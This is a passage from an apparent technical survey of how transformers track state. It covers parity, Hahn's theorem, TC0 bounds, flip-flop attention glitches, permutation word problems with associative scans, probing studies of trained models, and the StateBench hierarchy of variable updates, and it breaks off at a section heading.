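A transformer can work out the bit without storing it. If the last 0 is at position $j$ and the current position is $i$, the $i - j$ symbols after the 0 are all 1s. This number is odd exactly when one of $i$ and $j$ is odd and the other is even. An attention head can find the last 0 and copy whether its position is odd or even, and the feed-forward layer can compare this with the current position. In 0 1 1 0 1 1 1, the last 0 is at position 4 and the current position is 7, so there are three 1s after the 0 and the next symbol must be a 1. The same rule works for blocks of any length, so the model doesn't need a separate rule for each context.

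The lookup works under three conditions. First, attention must be sharp, because an earlier 0 may be at an odd position when the last one is at an even position, and averaging the two would lose the parity of the last one. Second, the model needs position information to tell odd positions from even ones and to prefer the latest 0. Third, the context window must contain a 0. A window of $2m$ symbols contains only 1s with probability $2^{-m}$, which is 1 in 1,024 for 20 symbols and less than $10^{-150}$ for 1,000. Shalizi is right that a fixed window cannot represent the process exactly, but the difference between windows of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens is far too small to measure.

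In other processes, the influence of the past may fade more slowly. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) bounds the loss from shortening the context for a broader class of sources with hidden states. The bound shrinks exponentially with context length, at a rate that depends on how quickly the source mixes.

The lookup recomputes the bit at every position. Trained models seem to compute hidden states of this kind. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) fits a linear map from the activations of transformers trained on sources with hidden states to the probabilities of those states, and reports that the residual stream represents these probabilities. This linear probe doesn't show whether the models found the state by a lookup.

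### The parity of a whole string

The parity of a string is whether its number of 1s is odd or even. No 0 resets the count, so the answer depends on every symbol and can't be looked up at a single position. A person would keep a running answer and flip it at each 1. A transformer can do this for only as many steps as it has layers, as with the chains of assignments.

A head that attends equally to all $n$ positions can measure the fraction of 1s. But the longer the string, the less one bit changes that fraction.

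| | $n = 8$ | $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the fraction when one bit flips | 0.125 | 0.0001 |
| Fraction when half the bits are 1s, and with one more 1 | 0.5 and 0.625 | 0.5 and 0.5001 |
| Standard deviation of the fraction in random strings | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Times the answer changes as the fraction goes from 0 to 1 | 8 | 10,000 |

For the longer string, later layers have to turn 0.5 into "even", 0.5001 into "odd" and 0.5002 back into "even". In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504, so all three fractions would round to the same value. Even with exact numbers, the output of a feed-forward layer of fixed size can change direction only a limited number of times as the fraction increases, so it can't alternate between "even" and "odd" 10,000 times.

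The spread also shrinks in pretrained models. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) measured one component of the first layer's attention output in Llama-3.2-1B and found that it varied less between texts as they got longer.

### Hahn's theorem

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves two results about parity, one of them for hard attention, where a head reads only the position with the highest score. It shows that fixing a small share of the bits in the right way makes the output independent of almost all the others. The proof starts by fixing bits so that each vector in the first layer depends on only a few inputs, then repeats the step for each later layer. In the end, 90% of the bits may still be unfixed, but the output depends on only a constant number of them, however long the string is. A long enough string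 therefore contains an unfixed bit that doesn't affect the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity, so the model is wrong about one of the two strings.

Hard attention can still check whether a string consists only of 1s, because a head can attend to a 0 if the string contains one, and a single 0 makes the answer no.

The other result covers ordinary softmax attention. If the model's weights are fixed, changing one symbol changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by $n$. Strings with odd and even parity can differ in a single bit, so the model's predictions for them become more alike as $n$ grows, and its loss on this part of the task approaches that of guessing. A recurrent network doesn't have this problem, because one bit can flip its state however long the string is.

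This limits a model's confidence but not its accuracy. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of 50.001% would be right every time if its more likely answer were taken. Hahn did not prove a limit on accuracy for softmax attention, and explained that proving one as strong as the limit for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

### Transformers that compute parity

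Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used this gap between confidence and accuracy. They wrote down the weights of a two-layer transformer that is right about strings of every length. It works as follows, where $k$ is the number of 1s:

1. A head in the first layer averages over all positions and obtains $k/n$.
2. At each position $i$, the feed-forward layer compares $i/n$ with $k/n$ and marks the position if $i = k$.
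3. In the second layer, one head attends more to even positions and another more to odd ones. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd or even.

If $n$ is even, the model's final score is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\, \frac{2 \tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The score is positive when $k$ is odd, so the answer is right, but the size of the score is always below $2/n^2$. For $n = 8$, the model gives the right answer a probability of at most 50.8%. For $n = 10{,}000$, the limit is 50.0000005%. Chiang and Cholak ran the model on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no mistakes.

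They also showed how to make the model confident. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can enlarge a tiny difference as much as necessary. In practice, programmers add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This limits the enlargement, so the model's confidence still falls as strings get longer.

The position vectors in this construction contain $i/n$, so they depend on the length of the whole string, which isn't available to a language model partway through the string. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) reviews two attempts from 2025 to avoid this dependence, one by Kozachinskiy and Steifer and one by Yang and colleagues, and adds a third.

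| Construction | Layers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Position vectors depend on the string's length |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | No causal mask, and no known limit on how fast position vectors grow |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | Hard attention, and layer normalisation with $\epsilon = 0$ |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Position vectors grow polynomially, and there is no layer normalisation |

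The four-layer version uses softmax attention and works with or without a causal mask, so it is the closest to an ordinary language model.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that one layer is never enough to compute parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length $n$. Parity has the maximum average sensitivity, $n$, because flipping any bit changes the answer. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The answer therefore depends on a fixed number of linear functions, which limits the average sensitivity to roughly $\sqrt{n}$.

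### Parity and TC0

Complexity theory gives a more general limit. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least a fixed number of them are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with such gates can solve using a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length.

Parity is in TC0. A two-layer threshold circuit can compute it for $n$ bits, $k$ of which are 1. In the first layer, $n$ gates test whether $k \ge 1$, $k \ge 2$ and so on up to $k \ge n$. The second layer adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 if $k$ is odd and 0 if it is even. With three 1s, for example, the result is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$. Chiang and Cholak based their construction on a 1986 network that works this way, using the transformer's $n$ positions in place of the $n$ gates.

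Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass if the number of bits in each of its internal values grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. For 10,000 tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 13, which is enough bits to store a count or a position. Models in use have a fixed number of bits per value, so the theorem covers them. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the TC0 limit to transformers with precision far beyond what is practical.

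Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. Transformers train efficiently because they process all positions at once in a fixed number of steps, but such a process can solve only the problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal expect other architectures that are as easy to run in parallel to have similar limits.

The bound describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. For any function of at most 50 bits, there is a circuit with very few layers that computes it, though it may need an enormous number of gates. We therefore can't use membership in TC0 to predict whether a particular model will fail on strings of 50 symbols. Nor does it explain the trouble with parity, which is in TC0. The bound matters for problems that are probably outside TC0, such as working out the result of many swaps.

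### Why training misses parity

Chiang and Cholak confirmed that transformers don't learn parity in practice, although weights that compute it exist. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this through sensitivity. The table compares three questions about a string of 10,000 bits.

| Question | Average sensitivity | Strings in which no single flip changes the answer |
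|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? (parity) | 10,000 | None |
| Are there more 1s than 0s? (majority) | About 80 | About 98% |
| Is the first bit a 1? | 1 | None |

Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer computes a very sensitive function with outputs 1 and −1, and is wide enough for its depth, even a tiny random change to its weights changes its output on long enough strings. The mean squared change is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the string length $n$. For parity this ratio is 1 at every length, while for the other two questions it falls towards zero. Weights that compute parity therefore sit in a very narrow dip in the loss. In their experiments, the dip got steeper with longer training strings for parity, but not for majority.

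*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) relates the steepness to the feed-forward layer, which has to approximate a function that rises and falls many times. It also cites transformers that learned parity by memorising the pattern of odd and even counts in that layer. The layer can feasibly memorise 8 changes but not 10,000, so a model can learn parity on short strings without learning a rule that extends to longer ones. Small models trained on permutations also use parity as a shortcut, which the next section covers.

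*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) estimates how much training a transformer might need to learn a general rule. For a version of parity whose difficulty depends on a number $k$, the estimate grows exponentially with $k$, but it is an upper bound, so fewer examples might be enough. Trained models already failed at moderate values of $k$, though they did almost perfectly on longer inputs in a counting task.

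A more recent theory uses the table's last column. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study transformers whose layer normalisation has no added constant. They prove that such a model with random weights almost surely computes a function with many strings on which few or no flips change the output. Parity has no such strings, so the settings that compute it at all lengths have zero volume in the space of weights, and random initialisation misses them. Majority has many such strings, and their transformers learned it reliably.

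By the same theorem, a transformer can't learn to report the first bit of arbitrarily long strings, although Hahn and Rofin list this as something transformers learn well. Both can be right, because a model can do well at the lengths researchers test and still fail at greater lengths. Chiang and Cholak found that models trained on this task could fail on longer strings. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ fixed the problem, which makes sense because the logit margin a head needs grows with $\log n$.

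Kövér and colleagues prove a much broader limit for transformers with the added constant, which models in practice have. Such a transformer can compute a function at all lengths with a fixed degree of confidence only if the function's answer is always the same. This rules out majority as well as parity, so it can't explain why parity is harder, but the results about sensitivity do distinguish the two.

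### The last written bit

Remembering the last value written to a single bit of memory should be much easier, because it takes only one lookup. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, using strings such as "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", where the letters stand for write, ignore and read. The bit after a read must match the bit after the latest write, which is 0 here. A head in the first layer can mark each bit with the instruction before it, and a head in the second can find the latest written bit.

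Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 512 symbols, in which 10% of the instructions were writes, 10% reads and 80% ignores. The models seemed perfect on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on sparse strings, with 98% ignores, and dense strings, with 10% ignores. The transformers made occasional errors on both, which the researchers call attention glitches. The number of errors varied widely between training runs, and even during a single run.

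A one-layer LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs and used a twentieth of the training examples. The standard transformer in the comparison had six layers and 19 million parameters.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for ways to reduce these errors. Larger models and longer training helped somewhat. Penalties that pushed attention towards a single position reduced errors about tenfold, but some heads then concentrated their attention on the wrong write, such as the first one in the string. Training on sparse and dense strings worked best, but only 6 of 25 runs produced models with no detectable errors. Pretrained models with around 10 billion parameters could do the task from examples in the prompt, with rare errors that became more frequent in longer strings.

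The models fail on both sparse and dense strings, so the errors have more than one cause. Forgetting distant writes would explain only the failures on sparse strings, where attention can also become too diluted to pick out one write among hundreds of ignored bits. In dense strings the latest write is close, but the head must attend to it rather than to the more than one hundred writes before it.

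A simplified head shows how these demands conflict. Suppose its score for a bit is a fixed bonus if the bit was written, plus a fixed amount for each token closer to the end. Writes can be two tokens apart, so for the latest to outweigh all earlier ones together, each token must add at least 0.35. But the last write may be 500 tokens back. Over that distance, position gives the newest ignored bit an advantage of about 173, so the bonus for written bits must be larger than that. The largest gap between scores that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 7B was 32.7. Real models encode position in less simple ways, but Liu and colleagues found that changes that improved performance on sparse strings often worsened it on dense ones.

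### Later work on the last write

*TRA* (2025) proposes that the same conflict between content and position information in standard attention is the general reason transformers fail on longer inputs. Its method, threshold relative attention, changes how the model computes attention weights.

*PaTH Attention* (2025) changes the position encoding so that it depends on the tokens between two positions. In theory, a two-layer model with this encoding can complete flip-flop strings of up to $n$ symbols with an error rate below $1/n^{100}$. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, as they do for ordinary transformers, but not whether training finds them more reliably with this encoding.

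*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) examines the preference for recent positions on its own. Its theory predicts that transformers without position encodings can classify strings by their first symbol but not by their last. Trained transformers averaged 99.4% accuracy on the first-symbol task and 57.3% on the last-symbol task, while LSTMs scored 100% on both.

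Another line of work connects the last write with parity through C-RASP, a small programming language in which programs count symbols and compare the counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under an idealised model of learning, transformers generalise to longer inputs on any function that has a C-RASP program. Parity has no such program, and neither does the task of deciding whether the last symbol other than "e" is a "b", which is the flip-flop task if "e" means "ignore". *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) argues that the lack of a program explains the persistent errors. In the experiments it cites, transformers generalised to longer inputs only on the problems that had a C-RASP program.

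The guarantee covers only problems that have a program, so the failures on other problems are an experimental finding. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the idealised learner as a series of transformers that are trained on longer and longer inputs and settle on one algorithm. Real training stops at some length, possibly before the transformers settle.

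Recurrent models still have the advantage on this task. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) cites a proof that state-space models can represent the flip-flop exactly with finite precision, and proposes a harder version in which the model must undo a write by restoring the earlier value. Overwriting a variable is also one of the four kinds of update in StateBench, a benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). A later section describes StateBench.

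These results are also relevant to the even process, where the last 0 corresponds to the last write. A transformer that predicts the process by looking up that 0 needs the same sharp preference for the most recent match. Weights that provide this preference exist, but a trained model could easily make the same sporadic errors, especially on strings with unusually long blocks of 1s.

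## Composing permutations: tracking an order through many swaps

A model can find the parity of a string by counting the 1s in any order, but it can't apply swaps in any order, because changing the order can change the result, as it did for the coin under the cups.

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. The set of all 6 permutations of three objects is called S3, and the set of all 120 permutations of five objects is called S5. Composing permutations means applying one after another, and the result is also a permutation. A sequence of two-object swaps can produce any permutation, which is called even if the number of swaps is even and odd if the number is odd. Composing two odd permutations gives an even one.

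In the word problem on S5, the input is a sequence (a "word") of permutations of five objects, and the answer is the single permutation with the same effect as the whole sequence. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives several versions of this problem in other settings. In one, five people each have a coin and trade coins in pairs. In another, a Python program swaps elements of a list. Chess can also encode the problem if the notation gives only the squares a piece moves from and to, because twelve moves are enough to swap two pieces.

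Merrill and colleagues point out that Kim and Schuster's boxes task, in its basic format, is not this hard. This is probably because its sentences name the objects being moved, whereas no sentence states which coin Emma has after a series of trades.

### Combining updates in pairs

A transformer that applied the swaps one at a time would need a layer for each, but another method needs far fewer layers. Suppose five slots contain A, B, C, D and E, and eight swaps follow. In the table, 1↔2 means swapping the contents of slots 1 and 2. Each string shows the order that a group of swaps would produce from ABCDE.

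| Stage | Combined updates |
|---|---|
| Input | 1↔2, 2↔3, 4↔5, 1↔4, 2↔5, 3↔4, 1↔3, 2↔4 |
| After one layer | BCADE, EBCAD, AEDCB, CDABE |
| After two layers | ECABD, DCAEB |
| After three layers | BAEDC |

In the last step, DCAEB means "put the object from slot 4 in slot 1, the one from slot 3 in slot 2, and so on". Doing this to ECABD gives BAEDC, the same result as applying the eight swaps one by one.

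The method works because composition is associative, so $a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$. The updates must stay in order, but a model can group them in any way. It can combine the last four swaps before computing where the first four leave the objects. The objects are never in the order DCAEB, so a researcher who looked only for past states inside the model would miss this step.

A language model needs an answer at every position, so each position does the same thing in parallel. If $h_{t,\ell}$ is what position $t$ contains after layer $\ell$, then

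$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1}$$

In each layer, an attention head fetches an earlier permutation, and the feed-forward network composes it with the one at the current position. The head fetches from 1 place back in the first layer, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. After $\ell$ layers, each position has combined the last $2^\ell$ updates, or all of them if there are fewer. Computer scientists call this an associative scan. It needs seven layers for 100 updates and ten for 1,000.

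### Why three objects are easier than five

The number of rounds in a scan still grows with the length of the sequence, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. For three objects, there is a way around this. Every permutation of three objects is a rotation by $k$ places ($k$ = 0, 1 or 2), followed either by nothing ($e = 0$) or by one particular swap ($e = 1$). Moving a swap past a rotation reverses the rotation's direction, so a whole sequence amounts to one rotation by $K$ places and $E$ swaps, where

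$$K = \sum_i (-1)^{e_1 + \dots + e_{i-1}}\, k_i \bmod 3, \qquad E = \sum_i e_i \bmod 2$$

A model can count the swaps before each rotation, then add up the rotations, flipping the sign of each one that follows an odd number of swaps. Both steps are counting, which threshold circuits can do in a fixed number of layers, so the S3 word problem is in TC0.

Nobody knows such a method for S5, and a theorem David Barrington proved in 1986 suggests there is none. He showed that every problem in NC1 can be translated into the S5 word problem. NC1 is the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input's length. It includes tracking any system with finitely many states, since a scan can combine its updates too, so any such task can be translated into tracking rearrangements of five objects.

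The translation relies on a way to compute a logical AND with permutations. Choose two permutations $a$ and $b$, and build a sequence of four steps:

1. If $x$ is true, apply $a$.
2. If $y$ is true, apply $b$.
3. If $x$ is true, undo $a$.
4. If $y$ is true, undo $b$.

If either $x$ or $y$ is false, the remaining steps cancel and nothing moves. If both are true and the order of $a$ and $b$ matters, the objects end up rearranged, which signals that "$x$ and $y$" is true. With five objects, some choices of $a$ and $b$ produce a rearrangement that can serve as $a$ in another AND, and so on to any depth. With three objects, the rearrangement is always a rotation, and the order of rotations doesn't matter, so the steps of the next AND always cancel.

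Each level of gates makes the sequence about four times as long, so its length stays polynomial when the number of levels is logarithmic. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve S5 at every length, all of NC1 would be in TC0. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and colleagues show that Mamba and similar state-space models have the same limit, whereas an ordinary recurrent network can solve S5 with one layer.

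S3 is solvable and S5 is non-solvable. Many experiments use A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects, because it is the smallest non-solvable group.

### Shortcuts to automata

The scan also works for updates that can't be undone, such as overwriting a variable. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied any system with finitely many states whose next state depends only on the current one and the next input:

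$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Each input $\sigma$ defines a function from states to states, and functions compose associatively, just as permutations do. A transformer can therefore track any such system through $T$ inputs with about $\log T$ layers. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than $T$.

They also prove that a constant number of layers is enough if the system contains no non-solvable group. The proof uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which breaks such systems down into counters and memory cells, somewhat as a whole number breaks down into primes. Counters need averaging over many positions, and memory cells need attention to a single one. However, the counters in this construction use a feed-forward layer that widens as the input gets longer.

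Liu and colleagues tested whether training produces shortcuts by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every system with finitely many states, including S5 and A5, the best model was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. But they reported the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable, with accuracy sometimes falling partway through.

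Transformers trained on parity also did worse when the proportion of 1s changed or the strings got longer, while an LSTM remained perfectly accurate. On S5, transformers could fail when the training data gave the correct state at only some positions, but the LSTM did not.

### How many layers are enough

The scan in Liu and colleagues' proof needs different weights for each input length and a transformer without residual connections. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) removed these conditions. Their transformer uses the same weights for every input length $n$. It runs a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and then nine more layers. If each layer can have its own weights, $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough.

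By this formula, a model with 32 layers could track any finite-state system through 64 updates, and one with 80 layers could do so through about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, apparently because they don't round the logarithm up.) So we can infer little from the conjectured limit on S5 about whether a large model can follow a few dozen swaps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives another logarithmic construction, for transformers that use ordinary softmax attention and low-precision numbers.

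Merrill and Sabharwal then trained transformers on 100 million sequences from A5 and measured the longest length $n$ at which a model was still at least 95% accurate. With $d$ layers of fixed width, the best runs followed

$$d \approx 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

Each doubling of the length therefore took about five more layers. Making the model wider helped far less. Doubling the width of six-layer models let them track about seven more updates, although this estimate comes from just four widths.

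In theory, solvable groups should be easier, but training results don't clearly confirm this. Merrill and colleagues compared A5 with a solvable group that also has 60 elements and in which the order of composition matters. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences with both groups. Either transformers can't express a constant-depth solution for the solvable group, or such a solution is hard to find through training.

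Other results show a gap between what transformers can express and what they learn. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) describes a version of A5 in which the model predicts how a series of rotations moves a point on a sphere. More layers reduced the error, but results for deep transformers varied between runs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives two tracking tasks with nearly the same structure. Transformers readily generalize to longer inputs on only one of them, and the paper argues that no earlier theory explains the difference.

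### Four candidate algorithms

A model that gives the right answers on 100 permutations could be using a scan or another method. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined models' internals to find out which. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations each for S3 and S5, used 90% for training, and trained models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families to give the current order after every permutation. Their main experiments started from Pythia-160M, which had already been trained on ordinary text. It has 12 layers, enough for the seven rounds of a scan.

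They considered four algorithms and worked out what results patching and probing should give for each. To patch, they changed the first permutation of a sequence, which changed the final answer. They then put back the original activations in one layer, from the start of the sequence up to some position, and measured how far this restored the original answer.

| Algorithm | How far the restored part must reach | What linear probes should find |
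|---|---|---|
| Sequential: one update per layer | One position further with each layer | The state is readable for a few more positions with each layer |
| Parallel: a fixed number of layers for any length | Only the first position up to a certain layer, then the end | The state is readable everywhere from that layer on |
| Associative scan | Twice as far with each layer | The state is readable for twice as many positions with each layer |
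| Parity and scan | Twice as far with each layer for most of the answer, but to the end for parity after a few layers | Parity is readable everywhere after a few layers, and the state as in a scan |

The eight swaps above show where the doubling comes from. At the input, only position 1 contains the first swap. After one layer, the final answer depends on the copy at position 2, which contains the first pair. After two layers, it depends on position 4, and after three, on position 8.

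Li and colleagues found evidence for only two of the algorithms, the scan and the scan aided by parity. On both S3 and S5, some models matched the first and others the second, even when their training runs differed only in the order of the data. Patching and probing always indicated the same algorithm for a given model.

A parallel solution exists for S3, but none of the models trained on S3 seemed to use it. Some computed parity in a fixed number of layers, which is half of that solution, but then used a scan for the rest.

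Li and colleagues stress that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient. A model that uses a scan should produce the doubling pattern, but another mechanism could too. The experiments are therefore better at ruling out algorithms than at confirming one. They count fairly strongly against step-by-step simulation, which would need about 100 layers anyway. The account of the parity-aided models is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify how they combine the part of the answer that parity leaves out, which different runs seemed to represent differently.

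### Parity heads

Knowing the parity halves the number of possible answers, from 6 to 3 in S3 and from 120 to 60 in S5. Parity is also easier to compute than the full order, since the model only has to count the odd permutations.

Models that used parity had parity heads in their early layers, which attended almost exclusively to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each attention head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. In a parity-aided S3 model, the top two heads scored 90% and 86%, while no head in a model with a plain scan scored above 4%. For S5, the highest score was 84% in the parity-aided model and 6% in the plain-scan model.

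The probe results fit this explanation. In the parity-aided S3 models, a probe at about the second layer gave the right answer a probability of one third, as expected from parity alone. In the plain-scan models, attention in later layers formed a rough tree, with each layer reaching further back. The tree had extra and crossing branches, perhaps because the scans for many positions overlap.

Models with a plain scan got better at parity and the full order together, mastering longer and longer sequences. The parity-aided models first learned parity across all 100 positions, then the full order. The plain-scan models tended to learn faster and reach a lower loss.

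### Steering a model towards one algorithm

GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had first been trained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan if they had been trained on text and the parity-aided one if they had not. Model size made little difference to which algorithm they learned.

Li and colleagues could also influence which scan a model learned by training it on another task first. When they first trained new models to predict only the parity of a sequence, the models later learned the parity-aided scan. Training on parity first also switched pretrained Pythia models from the plain scan to the parity-aided one.

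To push models toward the plain scan instead, the researchers generated documents from the six S3 tokens, varying how common each token was from document to document, as word frequencies vary with topic in ordinary text. Models that first learned to predict the next token in these documents always learned the plain scan afterwards. Pretraining on documents of uniformly random tokens had no such effect.

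The artificial documents had the same effect as ordinary text, even though they contained no changing state to track. The effect of ordinary text therefore doesn't show that Pythia learned to scan from stories and code and then applied this to permutations. Pretraining may instead make the model less likely to learn the parity shortcut.

### Where exact tracking stops

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, then their accuracy fell quickly. The plain scan generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The parity-aided models lost track of the full order at shorter lengths than they lost track of parity, while the others lost track of both at the same length. Accuracy can fall to chance. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a standard transformer tested on longer inputs gave the right order of five objects after 256 swaps 0.85% of the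 time, about as often as guessing among the 120 possible orders would.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, studied what a model can still track once it loses the exact order. They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on sequences of 100 updates from many different groups. The models tracked the exact state for a short stretch at the start, then identified only the class of states that contained it. In S5, the two classes were the even and odd permutations.

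For other groups the classes are different. The 12 even permutations of four objects fall into three classes of four, and the class of the result depends only on how many updates of each class occurred. At positions 17 to 100, a model trained on this group identified the right class 99.96% of the time and the exact state 24.98% of the time. It was evidently guessing among the four members of the class. The same rule predicted the accuracy for other groups without any fitted numbers:

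| Group | States | Size of a class | Predicted accuracy within the class | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even permutations of four objects | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.0% |
| All permutations of four objects (S4) | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| All permutations of five objects (S5) | 120 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The class of the final state is exactly what can still be known when the order of the updates is lost. Zhang and Li prove this for sequences of at least three updates. They also found that, past the positions where the models tracked the state exactly, shuffling the earlier updates barely changed the predictions. So the models were in effect counting updates, which attention can do by averaging. A5 has only one such class, containing all 60 states, and there the models did no better than chance.

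This extends the parity account of Li and colleagues, but many of their models went on from parity to the full order, whereas all five of Zhang and Li's four-layer S5 models stopped at parity. Depth may explain this, because four rounds of pairwise combination cover only 16 updates, but it can't be the whole explanation. S4 is solvable and should have a constant-depth solution, yet an S4 model trained for five million steps tracked the exact state for only nine updates. One transformer with a different training setup did learn finer classes that depend on order, though its accuracy on them fell from nearly 100% to 72% by the end of the sequence.

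Recurrent networks also learned in stages, but they could learn different partial information. On A5, they went through a stage of tracking the locations of two of the five objects, and most then learned the whole order. Following particular objects is easy when updates arrive one at a time, because the network needs only their current slots. A scan must combine the updates in the second half of the sequence before the objects' slots at the midpoint are known, so it has to record what happens to every slot.

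### From permutations to text

Researchers often cite Barrington's theorem as a reason to study S5, since other finite-state tasks can be translated into it. The translation shows how hard a task is, but a model doesn't have to carry it out. A language model reading about boxes could use a method entirely unlike a scan. Li and colleagues leave open whether the mechanisms they found are used for situations described in natural language.

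The studies of binding found that further training tends to strengthen circuits a model already has, so a model trained on permutations might be reusing something it learned from text. However, the language models in the boxes studies mostly gathered the information they needed only after the question appeared. The circuit for swapping two boxes did chain several lookups, but with so few swaps it's hard to distinguish a scan from a sequential method.

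The training is also very different. In these experiments, each permutation is a single token and the model receives the correct state after every one. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) draws attention to this feature of Li and colleagues' setup. Ordinary text seldom reports the full state after each event, and two recent studies suggest that this matters a great deal:

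- *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) turned the permutation task into Python sessions in which a program shuffles variables. Transformers could learn to predict these sessions only when the state was revealed densely.
- In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers that received only the final answer during training stayed at the baseline on all four groups tested. They failed even at adding eight numbers modulo 60, which models with a target at every step could learn.

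The permutation experiments are good evidence that training can find a scan under favourable conditions, but much weaker evidence that training on ordinary text does so. Researchers could test this directly by giving a pretrained model stories with 8, 16 and 32 trades, without further training, and checking whether the part they must restore doubles with each round.

A test of what a model can compute in a single pass would have to stop it from writing out its work, because a model that reasons in text can record the state as it goes. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports that three of ten language models solved all five documents with 1,000 room swaps by reasoning alone, while five solved at most one. Even a perfect score on these documents wouldn't show what a model can compute in a single pass.

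## StateBench: four kinds of variable update tested on current models

Many tracking problems are easier than composing permutations of five objects. For example, a program may set a variable once and never change it, or overwrite it many times without swapping it with another. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* therefore sorts tracking problems into four levels, each corresponding to a different kind of line in a program, and introduces StateBench, a benchmark that tests each level.

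| Line | What it does | Level | Building block |
|---|---|---|---|
| `let x = 4` | Sets a constant once | r-trivial | A switch that stays on once it is on |
| `x = 2` | Overwrites a variable with a value | Aperiodic | A memory cell that holds the last value written |
| `x = x + 5` | Updates a variable from its own old value | Soluble (or solvable) | A counter that returns to zero after a prime number of steps |
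| `x = y` | Sets a variable from another variable | General finite | A group such as A5, in which order matters |

An r-trivial system can never return to a state it has left. In an aperiodic system, repeating the same updates eventually stops having any effect. For example, running `x = 2` a second time changes nothing. Soluble systems can also cycle. If `x` counts modulo 10, running `x = x + 5` twice restores its original value. At the top level, a program can swap two variables using a temporary one, so it can produce the permutations from the previous section. Each level includes the ones below it.

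### Building a system from simple blocks

Krohn and Rhodes proved that a cascade of blocks of these four kinds can simulate any system with finitely many states. The input and the current states of the earlier blocks determine each block's next update, so later blocks never affect earlier ones.

The previous section's method for tracking three objects uses a cascade of two counters. The first tracks whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which determines whether the second adds or subtracts a rotation.

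A neural network can implement the whole cascade by stacking layers if its architecture can implement each block in a fixed number of layers. Feed-forward layers compute each block's next update. Knowing which blocks an architecture can implement therefore helps place it in the hierarchy.

### Attention and numerical precision

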